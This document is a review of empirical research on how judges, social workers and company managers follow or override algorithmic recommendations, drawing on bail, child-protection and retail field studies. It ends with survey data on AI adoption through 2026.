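Judges and child protection workers have used algorithmic advice for years, and official records show what they do with it when someone's freedom or safety is at stake. Most of this advice comes from simple risk scores, not language models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the tools that criminal courts use to predict reoffending and missed court dates. Most apply older statistical methods to a few recorded facts, such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The review identifies only one tool in use that was built with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

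These scores are only moderately accurate. One measure is how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who went on to offend or miss court than to a person who did not. Six pretrial tools did so between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The records therefore cannot show how officials would treat advice that was almost always right, or an adviser that could answer their questions. They are more useful for studying matters that depend on the official's position, such as whether a recommendation on file protects the official from blame, and whether people choose the right cases to override.

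### A recommendation without new information

In early 2011, a Kentucky court officer phoned a judge about each newly arrested person and could mention the person's risk level. The level came from a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The judge heard only the level, not the points. In June 2011, a new law left the checklist unchanged but added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

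In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. In data on about 131,000 cases, lenient bail (release without posting money) rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this one should have had no effect, because the label "moderate risk" carried the same information before and after the law.

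The law also required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To account for this, Albright compared defendants just above and just below each boundary between risk levels, whose predicted risk was nearly the same.

| Boundary | Difference between the two sides | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
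|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk | Risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high risk | Risk label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the lower boundary, the label had about 80 per cent as much effect before the law as after it, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. At the upper boundary, the gap in lenient bail grew by 6.2 percentage points after the law. Up to 1.6 points of that could come from judges who had previously ignored the levels, so the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16 per cent of defendants just above the boundary received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases.

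Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that, after June 2011, judges could answer critics by pointing to the legislature's recommendation if someone they released then committed a crime. In Kentucky, this protection from blame favoured leniency. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendations as defaults is based on the same idea.

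The data suggest that new information is unlikely to have caused most of the increase, but they do not measure whether judges feared blame. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature's wishes, or followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason. Whatever the cause, its effect was limited, because judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

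Mistaken recommendations can also influence judges. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which some recommended sentences had been miscalculated. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences judges gave.

### Bail decisions before an election

If judges follow algorithmic recommendations to protect themselves from blame, they should do so most when a mistake would harm them most. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants changed little.

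Accountability to voters therefore led judges to follow the advice more often without making it noticeably more useful. This is consistent with the earlier laboratory finding that the effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for. Voters are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but not about one whom a judge detained needlessly. The election might also have made judges harsher regardless of the algorithm, so the result is weaker evidence that judges use advice to protect themselves from blame than the Kentucky records, where the recommendation changed but the prediction did not.

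### Which overrides improve on the algorithm

Judges who override an algorithm may have information it lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether such overrides improve decisions, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of its recommendations to release.

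The difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a researcher assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved, or that every one would have offended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range in three steps:

- They held the release rate fixed. They compared a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm's designers does not lose marks for it.
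- They used the rota. Which judge hears a case depends on who is on shift, so judges working similar shifts see similar defendants. If one judge released everyone with a low score, misconduct in that group would show how all low-scoring defendants behave when released, including those whom other judges detained.
- They extended the pattern. Where no judge released everyone in a group, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate and continued the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

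Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

| Who decides | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, free to override | 83% | 15.9% |
| Algorithm alone | About 84% | 13.8% |
| Nobody (everyone goes free) | 100% | 14.7% |

The judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent however many people the judge released. Releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct among released defendants but raise the number who offend from about 13 to almost 15 per 100 defendants.

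Some of this poor performance may reflect defendants' finances more than judges' judgement. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as detained if they could not pay bail, so when a judge sets bail, detention depends partly on what the defendant can afford. The judges who did worse than the algorithm performed particularly badly when they set money bail.

The other 10 per cent of judges, about six people, beat the algorithm. This estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But the differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64.

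The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants with similar scores and similar criminal records. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked:

- Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither says much about risk. They were more likely to release people about whom court staff had noted a warning sign, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct.
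- Weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Better judges more often required supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- Weaker judges overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them over the next four shifts.

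In a survey, the weaker judges also put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, while years of experience and political affiliation made no clear difference. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the better group includes some judges whose results were too uncertain to classify as worse than the algorithm.

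The better judges were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, but no more willing to follow it. A rule forbidding overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Training the other judges to ignore weak signals might preserve more of the benefit, though the records do not show whether this can be taught.

Angelova and colleagues used the same recorded facts to build a better algorithm, a machine-learning model that would have cut misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points. About 95 per cent of judges did worse than this model. The judges never saw its recommendations, so we cannot tell whether they would have overridden better advice less often. The small gain is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's explanation that sophisticated methods have little information to use when the input is a short list of facts about age and criminal history.

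### A randomised trial with a judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw advice from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score calculated from age and criminal history. The advice recommended either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which does not. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from 1,891 cases. The figures below come from the researchers' counts.

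| | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Set cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent of cases, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

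Randomisation makes accuracy easier to compare, because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave if given a signature bond. If, out of 1,000 defendants in each group, 600 receive a signature bond and behave when the judge has no advice, and 615 do so when the judge has it, then the advice has led to 15 fewer people being given needless cash bail. Comparing how many people in each group receive a signature bond and offend shows whether the advice changed the other kind of mistake. In the trial, neither kind changed significantly.

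The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, far more often than the judge did, and much of the extra bail would have been needless. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is weak by current standards and had only a dozen facts about each person, so the result is little evidence of how a current model would do with the whole case file.

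This result may differ from the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including a cut-off that was stricter than the judge's own. A score can rank people well and still lead to bad advice if its designers set the cut-off in the wrong place. The trial also involved only one judge, who may have been better than most.

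Changes in opposite directions can also average out to no effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the trial, found tentative signs that the score led to fewer needlessly harsh decisions for women and stricter decisions for men it classed as risky.

### Choosing which families to investigate

The most encouraging trial was in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30 per cent. For a random half of families, they could consult an algorithm that scored each child's chance of entering foster care within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

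Teams could choose whether to consult the score, and they recorded doing so in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was narrowly significant (P = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, so the index result needs repeating. They found no clear effect on the number of new reports about the same children or on entries to foster care.

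Hospital records are a strong test of advice because they do not depend on the social workers' judgement or the algorithm's output. This trial reaches the last level of adoption described earlier, where outcomes improve.

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They were not just following the score, since they investigated no more families in total and no more of the children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history but did not take account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted teams to discuss how a family's circumstances had changed, perhaps because they spent less effort searching old files. The gains came mostly in the more complex cases.

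Uptake and override rates would not measure this kind of benefit. If a team reads a high score, checks the reasons for it and decides not to investigate, it has gone against the algorithm's apparent advice, but the score may still have improved the decision.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would make this a case of synergy. The estimate depends on modelling because the trial, partly for legal reasons, had no group in which the algorithm decided. Synergy is plausible because the workers had important information that the algorithm lacked. The bail judges also had extra information, but most of them used it badly. The social workers decided in groups and had to agree unanimously, and their training included examples where following the score would be a mistake. Any of these could explain the difference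 from the judges, but the trial did not vary them.

The evidence on a similar tool in another child protection agency is less certain. Grimon and Mills report that an evaluation by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted that study, leaving it too small to detect effects on children.

### Aims that accuracy leaves out

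A critic could say that these comparisons favour the algorithm because they score judges on a single aim. A judge may release a defendant who is somewhat likely to miss court because she would lose her job if detained, or because the judge thinks the system detains too many Black defendants. Counting that release as an error would treat the judge as less skilled for having different values.

Angelova and colleagues have a good answer for the city they studied. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The study also compared decisions at the same release rate, so judges who value liberty more highly were not penalised for releasing more people. The researchers then repeated the analysis with other definitions of a mistake. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. In separate analyses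 by defendants' race, age and level of education, and by the seriousness of the charge, the share of judges who did worse was never below 74 per cent.

About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer by this measure, so the less accurate judges were not generally giving up accuracy for equal treatment. The child protection trial had broadly similar results. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 children in that trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

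The answer is weaker on how many defendants to release. A comparison that holds the release rate fixed leaves out that choice, but somebody still has to make it when setting an algorithm's cut-off. Kentucky recommended leniency for everyone with fewer than 14 points. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, so the same predictions could have supported very different advice.

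In Dane County, whether the judge or the algorithm did better also depends partly on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge did better than the algorithm's score for anyone who thinks needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a violent crime. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge did better for anyone who thinks needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below those values, the data cannot show which did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no weighting at which the score alone was clearly better.

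The reply also does not apply to sentencing, where judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Reoffending records alone cannot show whether a sentence that departs from a risk score was right, because it may have been right even if the person later committed a new crime.

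## Field studies inside companies

Advice is easier to test in companies than in courts, because a company's managers mostly share the aim of earning more, and sales records show whether they succeed. Field studies can therefore trace a recommendation's effect on revenue or profit, the last of the four levels of adoption. Most of the tools they cover are forecasting or scoring systems, which are older and narrower than today's chatbots.

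These studies usually report adherence, the share of all decisions that match the recommendation, including those the manager would have made anyway.

### Overrides that cost money

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied software that recommends price cuts during clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers earned more when revenue rose, so Zara expected them to follow the software of their own accord, but many did not. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use it but could override it, while franchise managers were free to ignore it. In the winter 2010 sales, their prices compared with the recommendations as follows:

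| Manager's price | Zara-owned stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Same as recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. They seem to have kept using an older rule of thumb. Before they had the software, they divided the remaining stock by weekly sales to see when it would run out, and cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale.

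Suppose a shop has 600 coats, sells 50 a week at €40 and has eight weeks left. The stock would last 12 weeks, so under the old rule the shop would cut the price. If it sold all 600 coats at €25, it would take €15,000. At €40 it would sell only 400 but take €16,000. The software was designed to maximise revenue, even if some stock remained unsold.

The records fit this explanation. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to override for each extra week that the stock would last. Managers of Zara's own stores also overrode more when they had more prices to set, perhaps because the old practice of merging price categories saved them work. Franchise managers overrode slightly less in that situation, possibly leaving the extra work to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not calculate what each override cost. The pilot suggests that the software's prices earned more on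 average, but individual overrides may still have been right.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent when they overrode a data-driven tool.

Overriding the algorithm was also associated with worse results in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms in *Discretion in Hiring*. The firms recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The firms wanted workers who would stay, because half left within 99 days and every new hire spent the first weeks in paid training. Sites introduced the test at different times, so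 the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25 per cent longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers went against the ratings. They counted every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one, and divided this by the largest number of such pairs possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Counting only low-rated hires would have been unfair to managers who had few good applicants.

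For example, suppose a manager has ten green applicants, five yellow ones and three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. Eight greens were passed over for the yellow, which makes eight pairs of a hired yellow and a rejected green. The maximum is 30 pairs, if she had hired three yellows and rejected all ten greens, so her exception rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27 per cent. The average across the firms was 22 per cent.

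Workers stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average. Testing also helped less at sites with more exceptions. The researchers' estimates imply that testing lengthened stays by about 25 per cent at a site with an average exception rate, but only about 9 per cent at a site one standard deviation above average.

In the six firms with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers. This is evidence against the possibility that they were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4 per cent longer than the yellows, though the difference from the yellows could be chance. If managers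 had been acting on better information than the test, the people they hired first should have stayed longer.

The data do not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down counts as an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, so rejected offers are less likely to explain it. But the study did not assign discretion at random, and managers who make many exceptions may be worse recruiters in other ways. Managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn whether their exceptions worked out.

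### Overrides that helped

Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the car-parts merchants' overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool that learns from past sales has little data on newer products, so a merchant who talks to mechanics may know more about them. The merchant probably can't improve on the tool's advice about a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years.

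Research at another large retailer found a similar pattern. According to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary by the research team, managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or uncertainty was high. But their overrides could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. For example, a manager who fears empty shelves more than wasted stock may raise a forecast she believes is correct.

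*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Using the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, apparently because managers had been using their discretion to make better matches. The algorithm made the assignments itself, so the experiment does not show how managers would have used its lists as suggestions. In the same experiment, giving analysts a suggested completion date raised timely completion by about 4 points.

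Average profit can also understate the value of letting managers override automated decisions. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an automatic pricing fault that listed thousands of products at a penny each and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who would catch such an error may be worth keeping even if her everyday overrides lose a little money.

Overriding is sensible when the person has relevant information that the system lacks, but even then people may adjust by the wrong amount. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe a habit they call naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have valuable information of their own.

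Suppose a shop manager always gives the two forecasts equal weight. One week she knows that a street festival will bring in customers, and another week she only has a hunch that sales will be high.

| | Algorithm's forecast | Her own forecast | Her final forecast | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows about a festival | 100 | 160 | 130 | 155 |
| She has a hunch | 100 | 160 | 130 | 105 |

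Her final forecast is off by 25 in both weeks. It would have been off by only 5 each time if she had used her own forecast in the festival week and the algorithm's in the other. She gives the algorithm too much weight in the festival week, when she knows more, and too little in the other week. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both weeks, which looks like a reasonable compromise, so a company that tracked only this measure would not notice the problem.

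She would do better to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for things it leaves out, but to do that she has to know what data the algorithm uses. If the festival happens every year, past sales may already reflect it, and raising the forecast would then count it twice, much as the radiologists double-counted evidence from the same X-ray.

### A chatbot for small businesses in Kenya

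A chatbot may offer business owners several ideas at once, and they have to decide which to try. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs in Kenya access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs.

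On average, access to the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 per cent worse with it. Those who had been doing well may have done more than 15 per cent better, though this estimate is less certain.

The two groups differed in which advice they acted on, though they seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice. For example, a chatbot might tell a shopkeeper to advertise, offer delivery and cut prices. If she buys flour for 80 shillings a bag and sells it for 100, cutting the price by 10 shillings halves her profit on each bag, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same. An owner who knows her margins may skip that suggestion and try another. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School likewise argues that choosing well among the AI's ideas matters more than using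 the AI often.

Other research has found the opposite, that weaker workers gain most from generative AI. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a Wharton School review of 197 articles, cites such results for customer service agents, junior software developers and people doing writing tasks. One possible explanation for the difference is that a customer service agent can often use a suggested reply unchanged, and it will usually be better than what a novice would write. But a business owner has to judge whether an idea suits her shop, and weaker owners may be worse at that.

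The Kenyan result supports part of the plateau claim, because access to advice is of little use to people who pick the wrong suggestions. But a better model might still help the weaker owners. Picking badly does less harm when fewer of the suggestions are bad, so they could gain more than anyone from an assistant that asked about their margins before recommending a price cut. The experiment tested only one assistant, based on a model that newer ones outperform.

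### Reluctant people and unhelpful arrangements

Low adherence can result from the way a company organises work, as well as from staff distrust of the software. One example is a drinks vending machine business in Tokyo. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi developed an algorithm that chose each machine's products every week and updated its choices based on sales. It raised revenue in simulations. Revenue did not rise in the field experiment, because workers on average did not follow the algorithm, according to a summary by Kawaguchi's university, HKUST (2023).

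An earlier summary from HKUST (2022) reports that the workers had a financial incentive to increase sales but said they ignored the advice mainly because of the extra work. A worker who thinks the algorithm is right may still decide that a slightly larger bonus is not worth rearranging a machine every week. The company would have to give her more time or pay her for the changes, since telling her how accurate the algorithm is would not help.

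High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the advice. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. This made workers, especially the high performers, somewhat more willing to follow the advice. Workers may have liked being consulted. But the change probably also brought the advice closer to what they would have done anyway, so they could have followed it more often without changing their minds.

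Ignoring this kind of algorithm could keep its advice from improving, as well as wasting the advice the company already has. The algorithm learns from the sales that follow each change, so if nobody stocks a new drink, it gets no data on how well the drink sells.

At Zara, a small change to what the software displayed seems to have made managers more likely to follow its advice. In 2011, it began showing managers their revenue as a percentage of what their stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect on adherence. In 2012, Zara added each manager's figure from the same week of the previous year, and adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A manager with a score of 43 can't tell much from that number until she sees that she scored 47 at the same point last year.

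Zara made each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the stores it owned as a comparison group, even though managers there had helped to design the changes. Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by about 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this convergence would probably have happened without the changes, because people with unusually high or low figures in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Revenue also improved over the period, but average adherence was still below 70 per cent at the end.

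Yalcinkaya and Bidwell group the causes of low use by whether they concern individuals, workflows or whole organisations. Studies link adoption most often to trust, followed by fear of losing one's job. But researchers usually measure willingness to use AI with surveys. Questions about attitudes are more likely to reveal distrust than a workflow problem such as a badly planned delivery round, so the ranking may partly reflect what researchers chose to ask.

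The organisational causes in the review include poor training, AI projects with no clear link to the firm's goals, and data that departments do not share. When a tool lacks data, managers can be right to override it. For example, if the marketing department records promotions in a system that the forecasting tool cannot read, a manager who knows about next week's promotion should override the forecast. Connecting the two systems would remove her reason to override, whereas pressing her to comply would make the forecast worse.

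There is little evidence on which of these causes matters most. *Human–AI teams for decision-making in banking and finance* (Aksu, Morandini and Pietrantoni, 2026) searched three databases and found only 13 empirical studies that met its criteria. In those studies, the results of working with AI depended heavily on whether the organisation's incentives supported its use and whether staff understood it. But at Zara and in the vending business, people rejected much of the advice even though their pay rose with revenue or sales. Incentives may have to reward the work of acting on advice as well as the result.

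### What studies of single firms cannot show

Companies that let researchers in are probably not typical. Hoffman and colleagues point out that firms tend to buy a technology when they expect to benefit from it, so a hiring test might do less for firms that have not bought one. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. Zara, for instance, disguised its revenue figures, so readers cannot work out how much an extra percentage point of adherence was worth.

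Advice that raises one firm's profit may do so at another firm's expense. If a Kenyan shopkeeper follows good advice and wins customers from the shop next door, her profit rises, but the shops on the street may earn no more in total. To measure the effect on a whole market, researchers would need to compare areas where many firms receive advice with areas where few do.

The main gap in the evidence on the plateau claim is that each of these firms tested one tool at roughly one level of quality, so nobody knows whether Zara's managers, for example, would have followed better software more often.

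## Surveys and usage figures on adoption

Surveys can show whether AI use is still spreading across an economy, because the same organisations repeat their questions every few weeks or months. Studies of single firms cannot show this. Use of AI kept rising through 2026, but the share of companies reporting a profit from it did not. Most of these figures count access and consultation, the first two of the four things people call adoption, so they are weak evidence on whether people make better decisions.

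### Use has kept rising

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that republishes the Bureau's figures, continues the series to November.

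The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work, and its *Artificial Intelligence* gives the results up to August 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asks people in business whether AI has added to their organisation's operating profit. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the ChatGPT user numbers that OpenAI has announced since 2023.

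| Measure | Earlier | About a year ago | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census, old question) | About 6% (Sept 2024) | About 10% (Sept 2025) | Discontinued |
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census, new question) | – | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 25.0% (Nov 2026) |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 21% (spring 2023) | 45% (Aug 2025) | 53% (Aug 2026) |
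| US employees using AI at work daily (Gallup) | 4% (mid-2024) | 10% (Aug 2025) | 16% (Aug 2026) |
| Respondents who say AI added to their organisation's profit (McKinsey) | – | 39% (mid-2025) | 37% (mid-2026) |
| Weekly ChatGPT users (OpenAI) | 250 million (Oct 2024) | 800 million (Oct 2025) | 1.2 billion (autumn 2026) |

The two Census rows measure different things. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". A factory that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the rate among manufacturers jumped by 159 per cent when the wording changed. Joining the two series would therefore show a surge in late 2025 that is mostly due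 to the new wording.

The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". This seems to have made little difference, since the share went from 24.6 per cent to 24.2 and then to 25.0. In December, Goldman Sachs, using the Bureau's figures, also put business use at 25 per cent, up 0.4 points (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026)).

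Adoption appeared to level off in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the Census figures by employment and found that use had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent, and had fallen sharply at firms with more than 250 employees. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reported that Gallup's count of employees who use AI at all was also flat in the last quarter.

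Neither pause lasted. Tom's Hardware reported that half of employees used AI at work by February 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that use among firms with at least 250 employees, as measured by the new Census question, rose from about 30 per cent in February to 40.7 per cent in October. The Bureau dropped the old question during the dip, so nobody can tell whether the old series would have recovered too. But a few flat months in a survey are poor evidence of a plateau.

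The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* also suggested that growth in AI use in the technology industry might be starting to plateau, when about three in ten technology workers used AI daily. But use kept growing, and by August 2026 Gallup put the figure at 44 per cent.

Between 2023 and 2025, frequent use of AI fell from 11 to 9 per cent among production and front-line workers, while it rose among office workers (Gallup). A warehouse worker may have few tasks that a chatbot can help with, so better advice would not necessarily increase use.

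ChatGPT is still growing, though more slowly. It gained about 550 million weekly users in the year to October 2025 and about 400 million in the year after. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that the company had expected to reach a billion seven months earlier than it did, and that growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against the GPT-5 model and increased competition. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users by July 2026, but this figure is not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones because it includes people who open the app only once in four weeks. User growth can also slow because a product with a billion users has fewer people left to recruit, even while existing users rely on it more.

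### Why surveys disagree about the level

Allen compares figures for late 2025 from three American surveys that seem to contradict one another. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three could be true of the same economy. Suppose a town has 19 shops with five employees each and a factory with 405. If only the factory uses AI, 5 per cent of firms have adopted it, but the factory employs 81 per cent of the town's workers. If a third of the factory's staff use the AI, 27 per cent of the town's workers do. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms, though the pattern is less extreme. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms and employ 56 per cent of workers.

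Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in what each survey counts probably explain most of the disagreement. They cannot explain all of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's data by employment, which raised the rate only from 18 to 32 per cent, still 46 percentage points below the 78 per cent reported in a survey of senior executives. Allen's other explanations may matter more than the note suggests. For instance, executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, and Census respondents may think that only substantial use counts.

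The trend within one survey matters more than the level for judging the claim that adoption has plateaued. A manager who compares 18 per cent from one survey with 78 per cent from another could mistake a difference in method for a boom or a collapse in adoption.

### How much of the use is advice

Most of these surveys do not separate advice from drafting, coding or looking things up. The available figures suggest that routine writing and information tasks are common. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The most common use was generating text (41 per cent of firms), followed by processing data and creating images (about 30 per cent each) (@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026)).

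In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in ten employees who used AI at work used it to consolidate information, generate ideas or learn something new. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users now spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. This suggests, though only indirectly, that AI is helping them with routine work rather than changing how they make hard decisions.

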